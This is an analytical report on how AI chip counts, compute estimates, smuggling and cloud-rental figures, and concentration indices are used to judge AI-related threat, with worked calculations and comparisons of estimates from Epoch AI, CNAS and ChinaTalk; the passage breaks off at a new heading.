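# Measuring the threat posed by concentrations of AI computing power and chips

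## Why computing power is used as a sign of threat

Governments, analysts and AI safety researchers often judge how dangerous a state or company could become with AI by how many specialized chips it has, how much arithmetic those chips can do, and how large a model it could build with them. According to *AI chips*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Using such figures to judge danger requires several assumptions about how chips lead to harm, and people who quote the figures rarely state those assumptions.

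### Chips, compute and models

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of what an AI model needs. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) also design their own chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, and a single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

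"Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and people use it loosely. *Computational Power and AI*, a 2023 AI Now Institute primer by Vipra and Myers West, notes that it can mean the calculations a task needs, the chips alone, or the whole stack of chips, software, cabling and cooling. The most troublesome confusion is between a chip's speed, which is a rate measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and the size of a job, which is a total measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One A100 would need more than two and a half million weeks to do that much computation,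 even at full speed.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million Google TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e because each can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100.

Companies use computing power mainly for training and inference. In training, a computer builds a model by working through a vast amount of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions, write code or do other work, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Most training and inference takes place in data centers, which are buildings that house many chips and the power and cooling equipment they need.

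A company with a million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of that for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For inference, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimated that some 480,000 H100e could do the work of about 7 million people, counting only tasks that AI could already perform. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 people to around 300 million. That interval covers only uncertainty about how much work the chips could do, not about what the work would be used for.

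A claim that AI is "concentrated" may be about chips, compute or large models, and the holders of each differ. Google owns an enormous fleet of chips but rents much of it to other firms. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, is available to thousands of groups that could never have afforded to train it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, but makes them for other companies. Vipra and Myers West raise a separate concern, that scarce compute gives the firms that control it more market and political power, which would be a problem even if nobody ever built a dangerous model.

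### From chips to threat

Reading danger off a count of hardware takes four steps:

chips → compute → model capability → means to do harm → (with intent) threat

The last step is much older than AI. The political scientist J. David Singer wrote in 1958 that perceived threat is estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. Any of the four steps can fail.

Chips provide computing power only once they are installed and have electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The gap could widen. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, warns that as operators commit to chip deliveries further in advance, chips could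 sit in warehouses waiting for power.

Compute gives capability only if its owner uses it for capable models. A lot of it goes to other uses, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier labs, the developers with the most compute do not necessarily have the best models. Even compute used for training affects ability only indirectly. Scaling laws relate training compute to "loss", a measure of how far off a model's predictions are, but ability at particular tasks does not improve evenly as loss falls. Heim and Koessler describe apparent jumps in ability, and some tasks on which bigger models did worse, at least for a while.

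How much harm a capability leads to depends a good deal on the world outside the model. A system that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break in, or help a defender who runs it first to fix them. The factors Heim and Koessler list include the balance between offense and defense, how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to do harm, and how well society copes with an attack.

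Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and none of these correlations is perfect. Their real values are unknown, but suppose each is 0.8, which social scientists would consider strong. If the relationships are linear and compute is related to risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute then accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

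Assessments of the threat from computing power often include an unstated judgment about its owners' intent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host the data centers will shape who controls AI and how people use it. If democracies lead, they write, there is a chance of safe AI that reflects liberal values; if authoritarian powers pull ahead, they gain tools for repression at home and military dominance abroad. That may well be right, but it means that the same 100,000 chips are welcome in Texas and threatening in Inner Mongolia entirely because of a judgment about the owners, which a count of chips can't provide.

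Whether total compute is a useful sign of threat also depends on the kind of threat. A strategic threat is the danger that a state or company uses AI to dominate or coerce others. A misuse threat is the danger that someone uses an AI system to cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that compares AI with nuclear technology, some of which deals with advantage between rival powers and some with keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Total compute plausibly bears on the strategic threat, because dominating others with AI would probably take a great many copies of a model working at once. Misuse might take only one copy, which even for a large model may need only a few dozen rented chips, so a ranking of countries by compute is little help in working out where a misuser might be.

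### Why not count talent, data or algorithms?

AI also needs data, algorithms (the methods that turn data and compute into a model) and skilled people. The standard case for singling out compute comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They rated each input, and the finished model as well, on four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
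| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can its holder keep others out? | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Can anyone quantify it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Do few suppliers make it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Sastry and colleagues assigned these grades by judgment, without measurement, but the reasons for them are concrete. A large AI data center contains tens of thousands of chips and draws dozens of megawatts or more. Its cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, and Epoch AI's overview of data centers concludes from this that a secret project like the Manhattan Project would be much harder to carry out today. Chips are also physical objects, so nobody else can use a chip's capacity while one user occupies it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once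 it is published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Computing power is easier to measure than research talent because chips have published specifications that can be added up. Nobody knows how to add up researchers, and citation counts vary by field and favor older scientists. The supply of chips also depends on very few companies: TSMC for fabrication, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) for most of the fast memory, and the Dutch firm ASML for the lithography machines that print the finest features.

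Sastry and colleagues also caution that an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial building, and that finding the building doesn't reveal which models run inside it.

The four properties make compute easy to observe and control, which is what a regulator wants, but none of them makes it a good sign of danger. Using it as one depends on a separate finding, which Sastry and colleagues also discuss, that AI systems have kept improving as developers trained them with more compute. Analysts count chips partly because the trained models, which could actually do harm, are hard to measure directly. In Sastry and colleagues' table, trained models score low on both detection and quantification.

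### The comparison with oil and steel

A stronger claim is that compute is itself a form of power. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute to oil and to steel production capacity in the past because compute is also scarce, controllable, concentrated, and useful both economically and militarily. The comparison has become common in policy writing. In *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck*, Rostoum asks governments to treat compute infrastructure as they treat energy reserves or military production.

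On usefulness, IAPS cites reporting that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. On control, it cites the 1941 American oil embargo against Japan and notes that chip production today is more concentrated than oil production. Its evidence for scarcity is weaker. A flagship Nvidia chip cost three times as much, after inflation, as one did five years earlier, but the newer chip also does far more work. Rental prices are a better guide to scarcity, and the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier labs.

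The obvious objection to using computing power as a sign of threat is that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4 in late 2024 with its V3 model, at roughly a tenth of the training cost. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued that American export controls had pushed Chinese firms to use chips more efficiently, because scarcity fosters innovation. IAPS responds that developers use efficiency gains to build bigger models and serve more users. It adds that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would be taxing chip imports and companies would be selling off their chips, but they are doing the opposite.

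IAPS is right that more compute is better than less, but a rival with little compute may still be a threat. DeepSeek reached the level of a leading American model within two years of that model's release, at a fraction of the cost.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht disputes the oil comparison on different grounds. In *Datacenter Delusions*, a 2025 essay about middle powers, he argues that owning data centers gives a country no particular leverage unless it knows what they are for. He sees four sensible goals for domestic data centers: running a few sensitive AI systems, running all of the country's AI, training specialized models, and training frontier models. These goals require different chips, different security and very different amounts of money. Training frontier models also takes top talent, and most of the well-funded attempts to catch up have failed.

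A further goal is to become an "AI oil power" that exports compute. Such a country could put pressure on world prices, rescue a large economy that had fallen behind, or threaten to change sides in a conflict between the United States and China. Leicht guesses, by analogy with the oil producers of the 2010s, that this would take around 5% of world supply. It would also take cheap energy and the ability to repeatedly get new chips running quickly, because chips wear out and newer ones overtake them. (Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.) Most middle powers were planning projects of 100,000 to 500,000 H100e that met none of these goals, a position Leicht calls "No Man's Land". In a later interview that Tom Reed summarized, Leicht favored having such countries contribute data centers and other inputs to an American-led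 supply chain, including through deals that trade compute for access to frontier models.

The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. IAPS shows that it is very hard to lead in AI without compute, and Leicht shows that having compute is not enough. If both are right, a shortage of chips is decent evidence that a state will not soon dominate others through AI, while an abundance of chips is much weaker evidence that it will. Chips are more like steel mills than oil, because inference can't be stored for later. They give a country the capacity to produce inference for a few years, if it has a use for it.

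### False alarms and missed dangers

Compute is therefore an indicator, or proxy, which is a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. It can raise a false alarm, as when a huge cluster is being used to rank videos, or miss a danger, as when a small, specialized model has a dangerous ability despite its modest training compute. Heim and Koessler expect both kinds of error. They also point out that moving the compute threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a low threshold catches too many harmless models and a high one misses too many risky ones.

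The harm done by a false alarm depends on whether the model can then be tested. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using training compute only as an initial filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because it is an even less direct indicator of risk than model capabilities are. A false alarm at that stage does little harm, since the developer tests its model, finds little to worry about, and loses some time and money. Governments that watch each other's data centers usually can't follow up this way, because a rival will not hand over its models for testing. They then have to judge the threat by the number of chips alone, and a false alarm can lead to export controls or a faster arms race.

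## How AI chips are counted, and which ones the counts miss

No public register lists the world's AI chips. Nvidia reports its revenue but rarely says how many chips it has sold, Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, and smugglers have strong reasons to hide their shipments. The figures in public debate are estimates that analysts make from company accounts, news reports, customs data and satellite images. Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate datasets on how many chips companies have sold, who owns them, which AI developers use them and which countries they went to.

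### From revenue to H100-equivalents

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates how many chips Nvidia sells by splitting its quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware among the chip models on sale at the time, then dividing each part by that model's average price. Nvidia publishes the revenue. The split is based on what its executives tell investors, for example that Blackwell, the generation of chips launched in late 2024, made up "nearly 70%" of data center computing revenue in one quarter. Prices come from journalists and industry analysts, who often disagree, so the paper uses ranges, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or the similar H200 in 2024.

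They then convert each model to H100e by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, meaning calculations on numbers that take up eight binary digits each. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion such operations a second. An A100, the chip it replaced, can do 624 trillion. For A100s sold in the first quarter of 2022 (strictly in February and March, because of how Nvidia's financial year falls), the calculation goes like this:

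- $1.772 billion of revenue ÷ $12,000 per chip = about 147,600 chips
- 624 ÷ 1,979 = about 0.315 H100e per chip
- 147,600 × 0.315 = about 46,500 H100e

Because the inputs are uncertain, You and colleagues repeat the calculation many times with values drawn from each input's range, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. For this batch of A100s, 90% of the results fell between about 36,000 and 60,000 H100e.

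In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to check the model's estimates. He said that by October the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package as separate GPUs, so an analyst who missed the small print would have doubled the Blackwell total.

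Counting Google's TPUs takes more guesses. Google buys them through the chip designer Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year. Custom processors made up around 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Google probably paid about $12 billion of it. Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so You and colleagues estimate what one costs to make, from the silicon, memory and packaging, and add Broadcom's profit margin of perhaps 60%. This gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPU v7. In January 2026 they revised the model after experts told them that Google switches to new TPU generations faster than they had assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36% because a larger share were newer, faster chips.

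You et al. base their estimate of how many Trainium2 chips Amazon has deployed on two data center campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Epoch AI tracks with satellite data and company statements. The campuses held an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2s in January 2026. You et al. judge that this is about half of Amazon's total, which they put at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

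The numbers for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, are the least reliable. You et al. take them from other analysts, whose figures differ widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000, perhaps because it was counting only chips made entirely within China. Published specifications also differ, with 16-bit speeds for one model, the Ascend 910B, ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. You et al. estimate about 800,000 chips for the year, or 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. That interval looks too narrow, given that one source's chip count is a quarter of theirs.

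China's imports of AI chips also look much larger when measured by number than by computing power. Nvidia designed the H20, a much slower version of the H100, to comply with American export rules. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to only about 220,000 H100e, before the US government blocked them in April 2025. At around $12,000 each, that is some 1.5 million chips. Compared with the 4 million H100s and H200s that Huang reported for the rest of the world, this is more than a third by number but about 5% by computing power.

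### What 8-bit speed leaves out

H100e measures only a chip's peak calculation speed. During inference, a chip also has to keep reading the model's parameters and the text in progress from memory, and it often sits idle waiting for that data. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 3.35 terabytes per second, while an H200 has 141 gigabytes and reads it at 4.8 terabytes per second. Both calculate at the same speed, so each counts as one H100e, although the H200 is better for running large models. Those models also run on many chips at once, and slow links between the chips can delay the work.

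In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an alternative for Epoch AI in November 2026, the Inference Performance Index. It estimates how many requests a chip could handle at once while a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the model in the standard case already has 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) of context in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. The result depends on raw speed and also on the size and speed of the memory, the links between chips and the ability to calculate with less precise numbers.

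By this measure, a GB300, an upgraded Blackwell, has eight times the capacity of an H200. Measured in H100e, it has only about 2.5 times the capacity, judging by Epoch AI's figures for a Blackwell data center in Texas. One company could therefore run about three times as many AI agents as another with the same number of H100e.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that total 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times over the same period, from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Blackwell chips provided about 73% of inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of 8-bit speed, so an H100e of Blackwell chips could do around 2.7 times as much inference as an H100e of other chips. Anyone still relying on older chips had therefore fallen further behind that year than a count in H100e would show. But H100e probably understates how useful China's H20s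 are for inference, because Nvidia cut the H20's calculating speed to satisfy the export rules while leaving its memory fast.

The index ignores software. When Epoch AI tested GB300s on a real model, Kimi K3, they reached about half of the predicted throughput, according to the iXBT article. There is no reason to expect chips with less mature software to fall short by the same proportion, so the index may misstate how chips compare. The index also describes only one kind of work. It is probably a better guide than H100e to the danger that a state runs millions of AI agents at once, but raw speed is more relevant to the danger that someone trains a very capable new model.

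### Owner, user and host

An AI chip can be counted under the country of its owner, the country of its user or the country where it is located, and for some chips these are three different countries. Oracle, an American company, owns the chips in its data center at Batam in Indonesia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology, lists that data center among the sites whose tenants, who use the chips, are probably Chinese.

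To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's report to investors that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue. It divides this half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against their capital spending. For 2025, for example, it first assumed that Meta was still buying 11% of Nvidia's data center products, as in 2024. That would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending was shrinking during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power belongs to smaller owners, and Epoch AI doesn't have a full breakdown of them.

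OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so ownership counts are almost no guide to how much computing power they have. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a company that specializes in renting out AI chips), and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Where it can, Epoch AI estimates use from electricity data. OpenAI has said that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100e, give or take half a million. Google DeepMind's use is harder to estimate because Google has not said how it divides its chips among its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products, so the figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e.

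Figures by country, such as China's share of about 10% since 2022, come from customs records and Epoch AI's estimates of domestic production. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, which uses customs codes to map trade in computing hardware, warns that the codes cover all processors, memory and computer assemblies and cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. An analyst first has to work out what part of a country's computer imports is AI hardware. An import record also shows only where a shipment landed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) includes a similar caution about its own data on where the largest systems are, since customers can use many of them remotely.

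Which of these counts to use depends on the threat. If the concern is that a government could seize the chips in a crisis or cut off their power, the count by host matters most. Assessing who is training powerful models requires a count by user, which has the least public data behind it.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of leading AI chips to China since October 2022, and a black market now supplies them. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated the size of this market in two ways, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains ("diversion") and the other on chips on sale inside China. Since nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, the two estimates should roughly agree.

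The diversion estimate starts from cases in indictments and news investigations, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Most of that comes from two cases. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e, to a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only around 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centers. The missing 50,000 would be another 111,000 H100e. Neither case is proven. Prosecutors explicitly stated only that $510 million worth of the Supermicro servers reached China, and Epoch AI accepts that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Epoch AI also applies a general discount of about 20% for inaccurate reporting.

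To account for smuggling that nobody has noticed, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had detected about 25% of the volume, with a 90% range of 10 to 80% (a footnote in the report gives 10 to 60%). It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion, about 25%, and corporate fraud, about 33%. The argument for a higher rate than for drug smuggling, for instance, is that catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier deals. These assumptions give a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

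The estimate of 530,000 H100e is based on a detection rate of a quarter, so roughly 130,000 H100e must be left of the alleged total after the discounts. The same evidence would imply 1.3 million if the real rate were 10%, and about 165,000 if it were 80%. Most of the width of the estimate's range therefore comes from the detection rate, for which the best available evidence is an analogy with tax evasion.

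The resale estimate multiplies the number of black-market vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* reported nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20 and a single seller reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips, Epoch AI allowed for sales of up to 40,000 chips a year per vendor. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, while users arrange the rest themselves. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

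Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion, to get 660,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval because averaging lets errors cancel out, but they cancel reliably only if they are independent. These errors are partly related because both estimates depend on investigative journalism and some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the true uncertainty may well be wider.

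Two earlier estimates are lower, though well within Epoch AI's range. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covered 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025. In H100e, with 90% intervals, the three compare as follows:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
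| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Builds on CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates are far from independent, so their agreement is less reassuring. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of vendors and sales per vendor largely from CNAS. Much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI's count of chips is 24% higher than the CNAS one, but its estimate of computing power is 54% higher, because it assumed more H100s and fewer of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips were Blackwells, while Zakaria expected more H100s.

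More allegations have come out since April. According to ChinaTalk, Megaspeed had bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips by November 2026, compared with the $4.6 billion known to Epoch AI when it made its estimate. Epoch AI had already assumed that three quarters of the smuggled volume was undetected, and the new cases may be part of that, so they don't necessarily mean that smuggling was bigger than it thought.

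Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia sold them and booked the revenue, but they are counted under the wrong owner. Most seem to have gone through server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia, which are part of the quarter of Nvidia's market that Epoch AI can't break down.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Tencent had agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model that Nvidia may not sell to China. Ownership data list these chips under the Japanese provider. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. All of this was legal at the time, though a US rule of November 2026 now restricts it. Much of the capacity in the region is reserved for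 Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates upper and lower bounds on the total. For the upper bound, King started with the about 20 million H100e that chipmakers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting those that went to China or to companies that don't run clouds leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what American frontier labs use leaves 11 million. Sorting through the smaller owners lowered the figure to about 9 million. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported.

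King thinks the truth is probably near the lower bound, if the reports are accurate. For the upper bound to be right, Chinese companies would have to be renting practically every rentable AI chip in the world that American frontier labs aren't using. The upper bound mostly shows how little is known. Cloud companies may know how much they rent to Chinese firms, but as far as King knows, they don't tell the public or the US government. Even 670,000 H100e would raise China's computing power by more than 60%.

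Estimates of how much of China's compute is rented remain unsettled. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's analysts estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's compute. In November, using a new model, they lowered the estimate to about a fifth. But rented chips tend to sit in large clusters, which developers need to train frontier models. Counting only compute suitable for such training, the rented share rises to about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100e.

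Some physical evidence supports these numbers. Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. That is a reasonable guess, but the estimate for Johor depends on several like it. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs, which could only have rented or smuggled those chips. This is good evidence that such access matters, but it does not show how much access there is.

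ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total compute in two ways. Zakaria tried to add up every chip that China had obtained by any means, while a colleague, Corvino, estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. They did not share their numbers until both had finished, and both got about 2.8 million H100e. Corvino admits that the second method involved a lot of guesswork and that they could both be wrong in ways that happen to match. Still, if smuggling or renting were several times larger than people think, one would expect to see signs of it in what Chinese companies do with their models, and Corvino's estimate shows none.

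### Data centers that nobody has declared

In principle, analysts could look for chips using satellite images instead of financial data, since the images show large data centers' cooling equipment. You et al. already rely on such images for Amazon's chips.

Electrical capacity is a good guide to the number of chips when you know what kind they are. CoreWeave disclosed 850 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. A large OpenAI data center in Abilene, Texas, has 864 H100e per megawatt, and at that ratio CoreWeave would have 734,000 H100e. Epoch AI's more detailed estimate, based on CoreWeave's filings and Nvidia's sales, was 781,000, only 6% more.

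The estimate is much less precise when a building's contents are unknown. CoreWeave's figures for 2024 work out to 1,472 watts per H100 or H200, including the rest of the server and the network, which is about 680 H100e per megawatt. So a building that draws 100 megawatts might hold 68,000 H100e if it is full of H100s, 86,000 at the Abilene ratio, or none if it is a factory.

Small sites are the hardest to detect from above. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes an order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. At 1,472 watts each, these would need about 3.5 megawatts, which is normal for an industrial site. All 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips would need a little under a gigawatt at the same rate. A single building housing them all would be among the most conspicuous in China, but if they were divided among several hundred buyers, they would probably be invisible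 from above.

Outside analysts can estimate the size of a Chinese data center once they know where it is, as Epoch AI did in November 2026 with Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Finding the sites is harder. Federal Reserve staff (2026) use Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers but treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and Chinese authorities and companies disclose little.

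### Which errors could change a threat ranking

An error of 15% in Nvidia's Blackwell sales changes no country's place in a ranking. Leaving out smuggled and rented chips can. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* passes on an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median for OpenAI is 1.7 million H100e. The figure for China depends on what one includes:

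| What the count includes | China, in H100e |
| --- | --- |
| Legal imports and domestic chips | About 1.2 million |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | About 1.9 million (1.5 to 2.8 million) |
| The same, plus King's lower bound for rented chips | About 2.5 million |

OpenAI is well ahead of China on the first line, about level with it on the second, and well behind it on the third. All three lines are correct, but they measure different things, so a claim about OpenAI and China is of little use unless readers know which line it is based on.

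The ranking of the United States above China is far more secure. If 72% of some 20 million H100e are in the United States, that is about 14 million. China has only about 3.5 million, even with smuggling at the top of its range and King's lower bound for renting included. The order would reverse only if renting were close to King's upper bound. Counting errors do affect the size of the American lead, and therefore estimates of how long it will last. On these figures, the United States could have anywhere from about four to twelve times as much computing power as China.

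The ranking of AI labs by compute is uncertain. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost completely, so nobody outside the two companies can say which had more compute in 2025. The choice of unit could also determine which ranks higher, because their medians differ by about 10%, while H100e and the Inference Performance Index can differ by a factor of three for the same chips.

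Some judgments of threat stay the same even if the chip count is far off. For example, China could train a model the size of Grok 4 using only smuggled chips at either end of Epoch AI's range, provided the chips are in one place. If they ran at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, which is fairly typical, training would take about 50 days at the low end of the range (290,000 H100e) and nine days at the high end. However, the estimates cover how many chips reached China, not how many buyers they were divided among, so they don't show whether the chips are in one place.

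Misuse might take only a few dozen chips, far too few to show up in any of these counts. The smallest case on Epoch AI's list is a college student with six A100s, or 1.9 H100e, and the estimate that includes this case has an uncertainty of more than a million H100e.

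## Measuring how concentrated AI compute is

A chip count is a poor measure of power unless it is compared with what others have. Analysts therefore convert counts into shares, and often combine the shares into a single index of concentration. The same change can raise one such index and lower another.

### From shares to an index

The estimates by Epoch AI of how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 make a convenient example. (SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.)

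| Lab | Million H100e | Share of the five | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta | 0.996 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| Total | 6.127 | 100% | 0.222 |

The simplest measure is the largest holder's share, which is 28% for OpenAI. Another is the combined share of the top few holders, which economists call a concentration ratio. The top two labs have 54% and the top three have 74%. A concentration ratio doesn't show how the leaders' combined share is divided among them. The top three would still have 74% if OpenAI had 46% and the next two had 14% each.

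The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of every holder's squared share, so large holders count for much more than small ones. For the five labs it is about 0.22. Five equal labs would score 0.20, and a monopoly would score 1. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same score, in this case about 4.5.

Researchers who study war wanted something different. Ray and Singer (1973), in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, needed to track how power was spread among the major powers from 1816 to 1965, a period in which the number of major powers varied between five and eight. The lowest possible HHI is 1/N, where N is the number of holders, so the range of the index changes whenever a state joins or leaves the group. The Gini index, the usual measure of income inequality, has a similar problem at the other end: if one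 of two states has everything, it reaches only 0.5. Ray and Singer's index, which they called CON, corrects the HHI for N:

CON = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]

This is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the largest standard deviation that N holders could have. It is 0 when all the shares are equal and 1 when one holder has everything. For the five labs:

- 0.222 − 1/5 = 0.022
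- 1 − 1/5 = 0.8
- √(0.022 ÷ 0.8) = about 0.17

By Ray and Singer's interpretation, compute among these labs is about 17% as concentrated as it could be. Uncertainty in the estimates has little effect on this result. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its 90% interval and OpenAI at the bottom of its own, DeepMind would lead 39% to 19%, but CON would still be only about 0.25.

### Who counts as an actor

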